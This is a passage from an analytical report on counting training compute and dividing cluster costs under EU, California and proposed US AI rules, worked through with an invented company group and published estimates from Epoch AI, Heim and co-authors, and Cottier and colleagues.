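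The Commission uses a narrower definition for models without systemic risk, so one model can have two correct training compute totals under the same guidelines. Whether a model is general-purpose depends partly on a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and only computing that directly contributes to changes in the parameters counts toward it.

Heim and his co-authors propose counting a computation as training if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Frontier Model Forum lists principles but offers no general test, and its list leaves out several of the hard cases.

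| Computing | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Heim and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps lost when a run fails | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Discarded branches | Exclude | Exclude if only people learn from them | Exclude |
| Research experiments | No rule beyond discarded branches | Exclude if only people learn from them | Exclude |
| Generating private synthetic data | No specific rule | Count, including rejected samples | Exclude if other models could reuse the data |
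| Training a teacher model | No specific rule | Exclude | Exclude, unless the two models train each other |
| Generating answers in reinforcement learning | No specific rule | Count, under the general rule | Count |
| Safety tests | No specific rule | Exclude | Exclude, under the general test |
| Safety training | No specific rule | Count, under the general rule | Count |
| Further training after release | Report only the best variant in a set period | Count | Left open |

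### Failed runs, discarded branches and experiments

Long training runs use thousands of chips, so hardware failures often interrupt them. Engineers then reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and repeat the steps lost since it was saved. Under the Commission's general rule, the computing up to the checkpoint counts, but the lost steps presumably don't, because they contribute nothing to the finished model. The amount of lost computing is usually small. Heim and his co-authors cite an estimate that hardware failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only about 1% in the training of Llama 3.

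An entire run can also fail, for example if training becomes unstable after two months and the developer starts over. The failed run may have used as much computing as the final model. It is closer to a discarded branch, a version of the model that a developer trains for a while and then drops. The Frontier Model Forum excludes such branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Heim and his co-authors consider them a contribution to the field in general, like the published research that every new model draws on.

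The European Commission excludes computing that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. But if the developer merges the weights of a training branch into the final model, or uses them as its starting point, the computing that produced those weights counts.

Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each and combined into one mixture-of-experts model would count as at least 10^26 FLOP under this rule. Heim and his co-authors would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25 FLOP, because they argue that combining models mostly pools existing abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit their rule to hide computing, and suggest that regulators reconsider it if that happens.

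Excluding experiments probably removes more computing from the total than any other rule, since final runs made up such a small share in Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI. The exclusion has a good practical basis, because nobody can measure how much a given experiment improved a given model. If experiments counted, a laboratory that ran its own would also have a higher total than one that read about the results and trained an identical model. The drawback of excluding them is that the total doesn't reflect a better method, however much computing the developer used to find it.

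Developers can let software choose training settings by running many small jobs and passing the best settings to the main run, without anyone studying the results. The Commission's exception refers to "humans", so read literally, it doesn't cover those jobs, because no person learnt anything from them. The Commission probably didn't intend that result, since the jobs are the same kind of work as a researcher's experiments. But as developers automate more of their research, the literal reading could add much more computing to the total.

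### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains on synthetic data unavailable to the public must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for samples it rejected. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Generating publicly accessible data doesn't count, because a developer may not be able to tell it from other public text.

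The total also excludes computing used for a failed data-generation experiment if the developer discards all the results. This makes the rule for rejected samples odd in extreme cases, because a batch of a million samples counts in full if one of them is good enough but may not count at all if none is.

Heim and his co-authors recommend excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. A laboratory could train any number of models on such data or buy it from someone else, and they want a developer's total to be the same whether it generates the data or buys it. They concede that recital 111 of the AI Act expressly mentions synthetic data generation, so it is safer to follow the Commission's reading for the Act.

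The choice of which computing to count can change a model's training total considerably. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team, generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 used about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case because an unusually large share of its training data was synthetic.

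Much of phi-4's training data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In such a case, the developer knows how many tokens it received but not how many parameters the other model used to produce them. It can't apply either formula without guessing that number, and the error in its estimate might use up much of the Commission's 30% margin.

### Teacher models and reward models

In distillation, the larger model is called the "teacher" and the smaller one the "student". The student often learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the finished text. Distillation uses computing to train the teacher, to run it to produce the outputs, and to train the student.

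Everyone counts the student's own training. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training, even when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. They seem to count running the teacher, because its outputs are private synthetic data, though they don't mention this form of output separately. Heim and his co-authors also count running a fixed teacher but not training it. They see no reliable way to work out how much of the effort that went into one model improved another. If two models train each other, both belong in the total.

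Epoch AI considers the exclusion of the teacher's training compute a serious gap, because the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. It cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that retained 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Under the guidelines, a student trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the EU's limit even if training its teacher took 5 × 10^25, unless the compute used to run the teacher brings the total over the limit. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. The original RAISE Act addressed the problem by covering distilled models separately.

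In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the main model's answers. The Commission excludes the computing used to train the reward model. Epoch AI objects that the quality of the scores strongly affects what the main model learns, and that training a reward model can require millions of generated answers. The Commission's exception covers only training, so the computing a finished reward model uses to score answers appears to count under the general rule.

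### Reinforcement learning and the line between training and inference

The case for counting inference as part of training is strongest for reinforcement learning. Heim and his co-authors illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learnt the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a single move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, because the program searched through many possible continuations. Training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the operations that changed the weights would therefore leave out more than 99% of the computing.

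They include the games because each one depended on the program's skill at that moment and would have been worth much less for training a different program. The European Commission has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but its general rule and its rule on private synthetic data both lead to the same result.

By the architecture formula, a language model takes about 2 × P operations to generate a token and about 6 × P to train on it. If the developer trains on every answer, generation makes up a quarter of the total. If it keeps only one token in ten, it performs 20 × P operations of generation for every 6 × P of training, and applying the usual formula to only the kept tokens would record less than a quarter of the operations. The hardware method avoids this error if the chips that generate answers carry the same job label as the chips that update the weights. Many systems run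 the two tasks on separate machines, and someone could easily log the machines that generate answers as inference.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the computing used for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That pace could not last long, because reasoning training would soon have needed more chips than any laboratory had. But even a short period of such growth makes the treatment of generated answers more important than when the EU chose its limit.

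Ordinary inference doesn't count toward the total, including the extra computing that some models use to reason at length before they answer. In the invented group, the 75m hours of inference don't count if they only served users.

### Safety testing and safety training

The European Commission excludes processes that are "purely diagnostic", such as evaluations of a model's abilities and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. These tests reveal something about the model without changing it. The exclusion also lets a developer just below the limit test as much as it likes without crossing it.

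Safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, changes the weights and therefore counts. Heim and his co-authors advise against exempting it. It is often hard to tell whether a technique makes a model safer or more capable, and many do both. An exemption would also encourage developers to describe ordinary training as safety work. Counting safety training gives a developer near the limit a slight reason to do less of it, but it usually takes little computing. The study estimates that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers for all purposes, including safety, took only about 1% as much computing as pretraining.

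Computing used to test a model can later become part of its training. Suppose red-teamers generate a million attacks on a model, and the developer then trains the model to resist them. The attacks have become private synthetic data, so generating them no longer counts as purely diagnostic. If a log recorded the job as "evaluation" when it ran, that label would now be wrong for counting training compute.

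### Models that learn after release

Developers keep training many models after release. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pretraining run, and it treats all later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, as work on the same model. Separate rules apply if another company modifies the model.

This fits awkwardly with recital 111, which refers to activities "prior to deployment". A provider could argue that training after release doesn't count toward the total. The Commission would answer that an updated version is a new deployment, and that the limit would have little effect if a developer could release a model early and finish training it later. The Commission's answer seems stronger, although no court has had to choose between the two readings. California's law leaves less room for the provider's argument because it expressly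 includes later fine-tuning.

The invented group's model may need only a little more training to cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold. At 30% utilisation, its total at release is 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP. It would cross the threshold after another 2.6m accelerator-hours of training, about a tenth of what the group uses for reinforcement learning each year.

Compute is harder to classify when a model learns from its users' conversations. The training steps count, but the developer also ran forward passes to answer the users. Those answers are now private training data, so the Commission's rule on synthetic data, taken literally, would include the passes that produced them. Recital 111 supports excluding those passes, because the developer ran the model to serve customers and not to improve it. Excluding them seems more sensible, since otherwise a popular model could exceed the limit faster than an unpopular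 one with the same training. A developer that generated answers mainly to collect data, and showed some of them to users, would have a weaker case for exclusion.

One pretrained model can produce many fine-tuned variants, each above the compute limit. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers report only the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be expensive and reveal little more. This would reduce the number of reports without changing any variant's compute total.

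### From the cluster log to a model

To apply any of these rules, a developer has to match hours on a cluster to a particular model. It can start with the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. Slurm, a widely used one, can record who submitted a job, its account, when it started and ended, and how many chips it occupied. Developers usually add a label naming the project or training stage. The developer multiplies each job's chip count by its duration, then adds up the results for each label to get the label's accelerator-hours. It then applies the peak speed and utilisation for each type of job to those hours.

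Very large clusters produce more detail than anyone can use. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour. Heim and his co-authors therefore suggest that regulators accept averages for each stage of training instead of logs for every chip.

A job's label shows what someone expected when the job started. An engineer may label a run "experiment", then continue it as the final model because it works unusually well. The hours already spent on it now count as training, although the label would exclude them. A run labeled "pretraining" may also be discarded.

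Working backwards from the released weights is therefore safer. Each checkpoint came from a job that read an earlier checkpoint and certain data sets. If the developer has recorded these links, it can follow them back to the start of pretraining, list every job that contributed weights or private data, and use the labels to check the list. The method fails if engineers delete old checkpoints without keeping a record of where they came from, which is likely in a busy laboratory unless someone requires that record.

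When one experiment serves several models, its hours count towards none of them under the European Commission's rules if it produced only knowledge. If it produced weights or private data that went into three models, all of its hours count towards each model, because the guidelines contain no provision for dividing them. Similarly, the full pretraining counts towards each of three variants of one pretrained model. The totals for all models can therefore add up to more computing than the cluster performed. This is harmless for a limit that applies to each model separately, but nobody can use these totals to divide a cluster's costs, which have to add up to what the company paid.

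Suppose the invented group traces its model's history and finds that 5m of the 45m experiment hours were spent generating private training data. The table shows the effect on the model's total, assuming the same utilisation for every job.

| Hours counted | Total at 35% utilisation | Total at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (65m) | 8.2 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning (90m) | 1.13 × 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
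| The same, plus private synthetic data (95m) | 1.20 × 10^26 | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| The same, plus all other experiments (135m) | 1.70 × 10^26 | 1.46 × 10^26 |

At 30% utilisation, counting the 5m hours takes the model over 10^26 operations. They count under the Commission's rule, but not under the rule Heim and his co-authors propose if another model could reuse the data. California's definition lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications but not synthetic data generation, so the group's lawyers would have to decide whether generating data is part of "training" in the ordinary sense.

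## Ways to divide the cost of a shared cluster

The operations in one training job can count in full towards the totals of three models, but the company pays for the job only once. The cost of a cluster is therefore a fixed sum, and if one unit's share falls, another unit or the parent company must bear the difference.

The invented group has to make this split to check its spending against the FRONTIER Act bill's lower limit of $1bn over 36 months. It uses 135m accelerator-hours a year, of which 65m go to pretraining, 25m to reinforcement learning and 45m to experiments. The group excluded most of the experiment hours when it counted its general model's operations, but it includes them here because the bill counts spending on AI development whether or not it leads to a particular model.

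The group writes off its $3.0bn of chips evenly over five years, at $600m a year. Power, upkeep and staff add $150m, so the cluster costs $750m a year and $2,250m over three years. The table below divides the cost in eight ways, using three more invented figures: the AI unit reserves half the chips, it employs a tenth of the group's staff, and a cloud provider would charge $3 an hour for a similar chip.

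| Method | What it measures | Calculation over 36 months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered use, idle time unassigned | Development's share of all available hours | $2,250m × 135/438 | $693m |
| Metered use, idle time spread over users | Development's share of the hours that ran jobs | $2,250m × 135/390 | $779m |
| Reserved capacity | The chips held for the AI unit, then development's share of its use | $2,250m × 1/2 × 135/210 | $723m |
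| Headcount | The AI unit's share of staff | $2,250m × 10% | $225m for the whole unit |
| Revenue | The AI unit's share of sales | $2,250m × 5% | $113m for the whole unit |
| Running cost only | Power, upkeep and staff for the hours used | $450m × 135/390 | $156m |
| Outside rental price | What the same hours would cost from a cloud provider | 3 × 135m hours × $3 | $1,215m |
| Amounts paid | Money that left the group in the period | $3,450m × 135/390 | $1,194m |

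The group exceeds $1bn only under the last two methods. The headcount and revenue figures cover everything the AI unit does, including answering users' questions, so they would be even smaller for development alone.

### Metered use and reserved capacity

Metering charges each job for the chip-hours it occupies. The cluster's 438m chip-hours a year cost an average of $1.71 each, and development pays that rate for every chip-hour it uses. For chips, this comes close to charging each job for the costs it causes, because most of a chip's cost accrues with time. A chip loses value at the same rate whether it is calculating at full speed or waiting for data.

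Metering operations instead of hours would undercharge a company's researchers. Suppose experiments reach 20% utilisation and every other job reaches 35%. Development accounts for 31.2% of the cluster's operations but 34.6% of its used hours. Its three-year bill would be $702m instead of $779m, even though the experiments kept the same chips from other users for just as long.

Metering works less well when a unit wants chips available but doesn't always use them. A charge for reserved capacity deals with this by billing the unit for all the capacity set aside for it. The invented group's AI unit reserves 219m hours a year and uses 210m of them, 135m for development and 75m for inference. It also pays for the 9m hours it leaves idle. The advertising business also reserves 219m hours but uses only 180m, so it pays for 39m idle hours. The AI unit's half of the cluster costs $1,125m over three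 years, of which development's share is $723m.

Reservations divide costs accurately only to the extent that the company keeps to them. If the AI unit lends its chips to the advertising business every night, the reservation still assigns it half the cost, even though its logged use is lower. The group then needs a rule for the borrowed hours, and the simplest is to charge the borrower the metered rate.

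Developers that rent their computing must also decide which activity to charge for idle hours, since many contracts charge for capacity rather than use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518bn on computing over a decade, with about 80% of that non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

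### Who bears idle capacity

A cluster log records a chip as idle only if it has no job. A chip that waits while engineers restart a failed training run is still assigned to training, so its cost is allocated to training. The invented group's 48m idle chip-hours a year cost $247m over three years.

If no user is charged for idle hours, the parent carries their $247m cost as part of owning a cluster, and development's share is $693m. If every user pays for them in proportion to the hours it uses, development's share rises by 12% to $779m. This second method is simple, and the shares add up to the full cost of the cluster, but it assumes each hour of use causes the same amount of idle time, whatever the activity.

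The group could instead look at why the chips were idle. If it kept them free for the evening, when more people use its products, then serving users and advertisers caused the idleness, and development should stay at $693m. If all 48m idle hours arose because researchers insisted on spare chips to start experiments at short notice, development would bear 183m of the 438m hours, and its cost would be $940m. The log alone can't distinguish these cases, because it records that a chip had no job but not why.

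If the group counts yearly write-offs, none of these choices takes its development costs past $1bn. If it counts amounts paid, development costs $1,063m even when the idle hours are left unassigned. How this group treats idle time therefore matters less than whether it divides write-offs or payments.

Google has measured the effect of idle machines and overheads in its own data centres, though in energy rather than money. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the electricity used for a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. The researchers identified every model that served the assistant, including small ones that rank or route prompts, and matched each to its job and machine identifiers. They used power meters on the machines' supplies to measure the energy used each hour, and recorded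 how long each machine was assigned to a job and how much of that time it was idle. They then divided the energy by the number of prompts.

| Component | Energy per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI accelerators while active | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for the product | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |
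| Total | 0.24 Wh |

A narrower method, closer to earlier benchmark studies, gave only 0.10 Wh. It counts only active accelerators and takes its data from the most efficient tenth of data centres. Counting all four components at those sites would give about 0.17 Wh. The wider boundary and the more representative sample therefore contribute about equally to the difference, each raising the result by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.7.

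Elsworth and colleagues follow the reserved-capacity rule, charging idle machines to the product they are kept ready for. Their study is good evidence that a large company can trace idle time to a product, but it doesn't give a percentage that an accountant could use. An idle machine draws less power than a busy one but loses value just as fast, so idle time probably makes up a larger share of cost than of energy. The study also leaves out training, where the pattern of idle time may be quite different.

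Some developers have few idle chips whose cost must be divided. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's prospectus describes a business that has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can serve.

### Headcount and revenue

Companies like to divide costs they can't meter by headcount or revenue, because both figures are easy to find and hard to dispute. Headcount makes sense for offices or payroll software, since those costs grow with the number of employees, but a cluster's cost doesn't grow that way. One researcher can start a job that occupies 10,000 chips, while a sales department of 500 people may use none.

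In the hypothetical group, the AI unit uses 210m of the 390m busy hours, or 54%. If the group divides the cost by headcount, the AI unit pays 10% and the advertising business pays most of the rest. A reader of the two units' accounts would then conclude that AI was a minor activity.

Revenue gives the lowest figure in the table because a young AI business may use a great deal of computing before it sells much. A revenue key measures how much a unit can afford, or perhaps how much it has benefited so far. It also distorts a spending test, because a unit's recorded spending can change when its computing does not. If the AI unit's sales doubled while the group's other sales and everyone's use of the cluster stayed the same, its share of the cost would almost double, from $113m to $214m. If the advertising business sold more, the AI unit's recorded spending would fall without any change in what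 it trained.

Some outside estimates that seem to divide costs by revenue instead reproduce the company's own allocation. Epoch AI inferred that Anthropic spent $2.7bn on inference in 2025 from a reported revenue of $4.5bn and a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, so the other 60% should be that cost. But Anthropic had to decide which computing counted as serving customers before it could calculate the margin, so the estimate reflects that decision (assuming the reports are accurate) and can't be used to check it.

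### How long the chips last

Yearly depreciation depends on how long the owner expects to use the chips. The five-year life in the invented group's accounts is an assumption, and a shorter or longer one would change the result considerably.

| Assumed life | Yearly write-off | Cost of the cluster over 36 months | Development's share (135/390) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1,000m | $3,450m | $1,194m |
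| 4 years | $750m | $2,700m | $935m |
| 5 years | $600m | $2,250m | $779m |
| 6 years | $500m | $1,950m | $675m |
| 7 years | $429m | $1,736m | $601m |

The group passes $1bn if it expects the chips to last less than about three years and eight months. If it expects them to last exactly three years, the write-offs in the period equal the purchase price, so the result is the same as counting the amounts paid.

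The effect is as strong in more realistic models. Epoch AI's central estimate for a typical US data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment is about $8.5bn a year. That rises to about $13bn if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7bn if it lasts seven.

Epoch AI's figure includes something that the invented group's doesn't, the cost of the money tied up in the hardware. It multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, which works like the repayments on a loan. For a life of n years and a yearly rate of return i, the factor is:

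i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

Epoch AI uses an annual cost factor of 0.24 for servers and networking, which is consistent with a five-year life and a return of about 6.4%. For the invented group's $3.0bn, this factor gives $720m a year instead of $600m and raises development's cost over three years from $779m to $903m. An economist would want to include the return, because the group could have earned it by investing the money elsewhere. A law that counts amounts "paid or incurred" might include interest on a loan, but it would be hard to argue that it includes a return that shareholders went without.

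Writing off the same amount each year is also only a convention. Chips tend to lose value fastest when they are new, because better ones keep arriving. To estimate what developers had spent on training, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reduced the value of hardware by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which chips' performance per dollar had been improving. At that rate, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two.

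On this basis the invented group's chips lose $827m of value in the first year, $599m in the second and $434m in the third. The three-year total of $1,860m is close to the $1,800m from writing the chips off evenly, so the cost of development hardly changes ($799m instead of $779m). The effect on a single model is larger. The general model from the first year is charged almost twice as much for hardware as the one from the third, although both used the same chips for the same number of hours.

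A company also has to decide which equipment belongs in the pool. In the estimates by Cottier and colleagues, accelerators made up 44% of the average cost of hardware and energy. The rest of the server accounted for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for most of the remainder. A group that left the network in a corporate budget instead of charging it to its AI unit would miss about a sixth of the cost. If the pool includes buildings, their cost should be spread over a longer period, because they outlast several generations of chips. Epoch AI annualises building costs with a factor of 0.13. The invented group's price, which works out at $60,000 per accelerator, includes the server and network but not the building.

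### Cash paid, depreciation or running cost

The choice between cash and depreciation is partly about timing. The FRONTIER Act bill appears to favour cash. In its first 36 months, the invented group pays $3,000m for chips and $450m to run them, and development's share of the total is $1,194m. That share falls to $156m once the purchase drops out of the 36-month window. Straight-line depreciation would still give $779m at that point, because the chips have two years of accounting life left.

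If a second group rented the same 135m hours a year at $3 an hour, its costs would not jump, because it would pay $1,215m in every 36-month period. Both groups would train the same models, but only the renter would stay above $1bn for as long as it kept training.

The cash figure also depends on a forecast, because it divides the price of chips that will last five years by how the group used them in the first three. If the group then moves all of them to inference and advertising, development will have used 405m of the 1,950m busy hours over the chips' life, or 20.8%. Its share of the purchase price would be $623m, and adding $156m of running cost would bring the total to $779m, the same as the depreciation figure. Letting companies divide a purchase by expected lifetime use can therefore remove much of the difference between cash and depreciation, and it gives a company near the limit a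 reason to predict that its chips will soon stop being used for training.

Counting only the running cost leaves out the purchase price. This is the right figure for an engineer deciding whether one more experiment is worthwhile on chips the company has already bought. Leaving those chips idle wouldn't recover their price, so if no other job is waiting, only the electricity and perhaps some wear matter.

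Running cost is a nearly useless measure of how much a company spends on AI. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre needs $38bn of investment up front and $0.9bn a year to run. The full yearly cost in Epoch AI's model is $8.5bn, so running cost is only about a tenth of the total. It is a fifth in the invented group, which makes the method look better than it probably would at a real company.

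### The outside rental price

The remaining method, which California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used, values each hour at what a cloud provider would charge. At that rate, 405m hours come to $1,215m if the price is $3 an hour and $810m if it is $2. The group reaches $1bn at about $2.47 an hour.

The group's own cost, with idle time spread over users, is $1.92 per busy hour. A provider has to charge more than that to cover its buildings, unrented hours and profit. The provider's price already allows for its idle chips, so a group that uses the rental method shouldn't add its own idle hours.

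Cottier and colleagues have the best-known comparison of the two approaches, although it is now historical. They looked at models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released, from late 2015 to the end of 2023. For each model they estimated the cost of the final training run from the hardware's loss of value:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

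The 0.32 is the yearly depreciation rate, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude converted to a natural logarithm. This estimate also includes the cost of energy. The other estimate multiplies chip-hours by a cloud price from around the time of training.

On average, the rental estimates were about twice as high as the amortised ones. Cottier and colleagues think the rental figures are too high for most frontier models, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private terms. Cloud providers had quoted them prices well below the published ones, so they had already tried to allow for discounts by using the price for a three-year commitment, even where a developer had probably committed for less time. Part of the gap may also come from costs the amortised figure leaves out, such as the data centre building and its maintenance staff.

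Costs grew at nearly the same rate under both methods, 2.4 times a year for the amortised estimates and 2.5 times for the rental ones, so either method can be used to follow the trend. The choice of method matters more when checking whether one developer has passed a fixed limit, because a twofold difference between the estimates is easily enough to change the answer.

Buying the hardware costs far more than either estimate. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final run had an amortised cost of $40m, while the chips, servers and network cost $800m to buy. The final run used only a small part of the hardware's life, and the rest remained available for other work. A rule based on amounts paid would still start from the $800m, and its result would depend on how much of that other work counted as development.

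They also tested how much their depreciation rate mattered. A slower rate of 0.10 lowered the amortised costs by 15% on average, and a faster one of 0.18 raised them by 10%. The effect is modest because, with faster depreciation, the chips lose more of their remaining value during training but are worth less when training begins. The overall uncertainty is much larger, a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, mainly because outsiders don't know the chip-hours or the price.

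Estimates could be checked against real costs for only two models, and a different method came closer for each. BLOOM was an open language model whose developers had a grant of about €3m for the whole project. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests a cost of around $1.2m. This figure is itself an allocation, since it divides the grant in proportion to energy use. It is nearer to the amortised estimate of $0.8m to $0.9m than to the rental estimate of $2.0m. For Meta's OPT-175B, the training logbook lists 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98m. Here the rental estimate of $1.5m was closer, and the amortised estimate of $0.7m was much too low.

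For a company that designs its own chips, the gap between cost and market price can be wider. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated their value in two ways. A TPU v4 chip cost roughly $2,200 to manufacture, while an Nvidia chip of equal performance would have cost about $12,100. The manufacturing figure understates the full cost because it omits chip design. Still, Google might report several times less spending than a rival with the same computing capacity if both count what they paid, and about the same amount if both use rental prices.

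There are few newer figures for the amortised series. A chart that Poleg derives from Epoch AI's model database, with data to July 2026, shows that the record cost of a training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which would put it near $400m. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the cost would have risen about eighteenfold by then, so the trend may have slowed. The chart may also be missing the most expensive runs, since it covers only models for which Epoch AI has a cost estimate.

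No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with rental prices, and without one the factor of two shouldn't be applied to 2026. The price of an hour now varies a lot with the contract. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Anthropic attributed a fall in its operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to $5bn of "higher-cost short-term compute". A company in that position has cheap and expensive hours in the same fleet. It can charge every activity the average price, or charge the expensive hours to the activity that made it rent them. If customers' demand used up the long-term capacity and pushed research onto the short-term chips, the log would record research on the expensive machines, even though customers caused the expense.

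Using a high outside price makes some economic sense when chips are scarce. Anthropic can't sell the hours it spends on research, and Tom's Hardware calculates that the company earned $2.08 of revenue for every dollar of computing in the second quarter of 2026. The real cost of an hour of research is the lost income for a business in that situation, but close to the running cost for one with idle chips. Neither figure is much use for a spending limit, because both change with demand while the bill for the cluster stays the same.

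### Chips of different generations

The invented group has one type of chip, so its hours are all alike. Real fleets mix several generations, and an hour on a new chip is worth more than an hour on an old one. Epoch AI accounts for this by converting every developer's fleet into an equivalent number of H100s. That unit is sensible for comparing capacity, but it isn't necessarily right for dividing a bill.

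For example, Nvidia's A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and cost about $15,000 in 2020. The older V100 reaches 125 trillion and cost about $11,500 in 2018. Suppose a cluster has equal numbers of each, and the AI laboratory runs on the A100s for the same number of hours as the advertising business runs on the V100s.

| Weight given to each hour | Laboratory's share of the chips' cost |
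|---|---|
| All hours equal | 50% |
| Peak speed | 71% |
| Purchase price | 57% |

Speed weights divide the cost according to how much computing each unit got, while price weights divide it according to what the company paid for the chips each unit used. Price weights are closer to what a spending test measures. A company can get the same result as price weights without using weights by keeping a separate cost pool for each chip generation, provided its log records which chips each job used.

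With separate pools, each user's share again depends on the age of its chips. If the V100s are fully written off, the advertising business pays only for their power and upkeep, and the laboratory bears all the remaining depreciation. Conversely, a laboratory that trained on old chips would appear to have almost no training costs under depreciation or amounts paid, though a cloud provider would still charge for those hours.

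### Labels that move the total

So far every method has used the same 135m hours. The log's labels decide that number, and small changes to them can matter as much as the choice of method. Reinforcement learning is the obvious case, because so much of it is inference. Suppose the group labels all 25m hours of reinforcement learning as inference. Development then falls to 110m hours a year:

- Outside rental price: 3 × 110m × $3 = $990m, down from $1,215m.
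- Amounts paid: $3,450m × 110/390 = $973m, down from $1,194m.

Both methods had put the group over $1bn, and now neither does. The cluster ran exactly the same jobs.

An honest mistake would probably relabel fewer hours, because a group that logs only the generating machines as inference would still label the weight updates as training. If it trains on one in ten of the tokens it generates, generation takes about 77% of the operations in reinforcement learning. At equal utilisation, that is 19m of the 25m hours, and relabelling them would still leave the cost of development at $1,024m in amounts paid or $1,042m at the rental price. The group would have to relabel about 22m hours to get below the limit in amounts paid, or about 24m at the rental price. But the generating machines probably run at lower utilisation than the others, so their share of the hours could be large enough to bring the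 cost below the limit.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that developers will exploit narrow definitions in this way. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, for which the developer reported direct development costs of less than $6m. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. They recommend counting all of a project's technical costs, including discarded branches and teacher models, and itemising them in a report that justifies each estimate and exemption. Such a report would at least list the invented group's 25m relabelled hours separately.

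Their principles would not settle the group's total, however. Casper and colleagues define development to exclude human labour, operations and buying hardware, which make up most of a cluster owner's bill. Read literally, the definition excludes the $3.0bn purchase that the FRONTIER Act bill seems to include. They were presumably thinking of a developer that buys computing by the hour, at a price that already includes the cost of the hardware.

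Labelling more jobs as development can also raise the total. If training the advertising-ranking models counts as development, development uses 195m hours a year. With five-year write-offs and idle time spread over users, it then costs $2,250m × 195/390 = $1,125m, compared with $779m without those models. So if two groups label their jobs differently, the one that counts depreciation can be above the limit while the one that counts cash is below it.

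These figures leave out researchers' pay, which the bill also counts. Cottier and colleagues examined four models in detail, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that research staff costs, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of total development cost. At 29%, the invented group's $779m of computing would come with about $318m of staff costs, for a total of $1,097m. At the same share, the $693m that results from leaving idle time unassigned would become about $977m, just short of the limit.

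## What segment reports reveal about AI spending

Outsiders can't apply any of these methods to a real company because they don't have its cluster log, but they can read its published accounts. Listed groups must report the results of their main businesses separately. Whether AI development is reported as one of those businesses depends largely on how the group's managers organise their internal information.

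### How the rules define a segment

Listed companies in the United States follow ASC 280, from the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Many other countries use IFRS 8, from the International Accounting Standards Board. Both define an operating segment, in nearly the same words, as a part of the company whose business may earn revenue and incur expenses, that has its own financial information, and whose results the "chief operating decision maker", usually the chief executive, regularly reviews to assign resources and judge performance.

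Two groups with identical clusters can therefore report them differently. The invented group has two operating segments if its chief executive reviews separate results for advertising and for the AI unit. If the chief executive sees only one set of results for the whole business, the group has one segment, and its segment note contains nothing about AI.

Under the size tests, a company must report a segment separately if the segment reaches 10% of the combined revenue, profit or loss, or assets of all segments. The invented group's AI unit brings in 5% of revenue, so it fails the revenue test, but it could still qualify through its losses or its share of the chips.

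A laboratory that sells nothing may not be a segment. Under both standards, headquarters and other functions that earn no revenue, or only incidental revenue, aren't operating segments. A company can leave their costs out of every segment and show them as a separate item when it reconciles the segments' results with the group's.

Both standards require a "reasonable basis" for any cost a company allocates to a segment, but neither prescribes an allocation key. The company reports the profit measure that its managers use, even if that measure differs from the one in the main accounts.

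### What the 2023 amendment added

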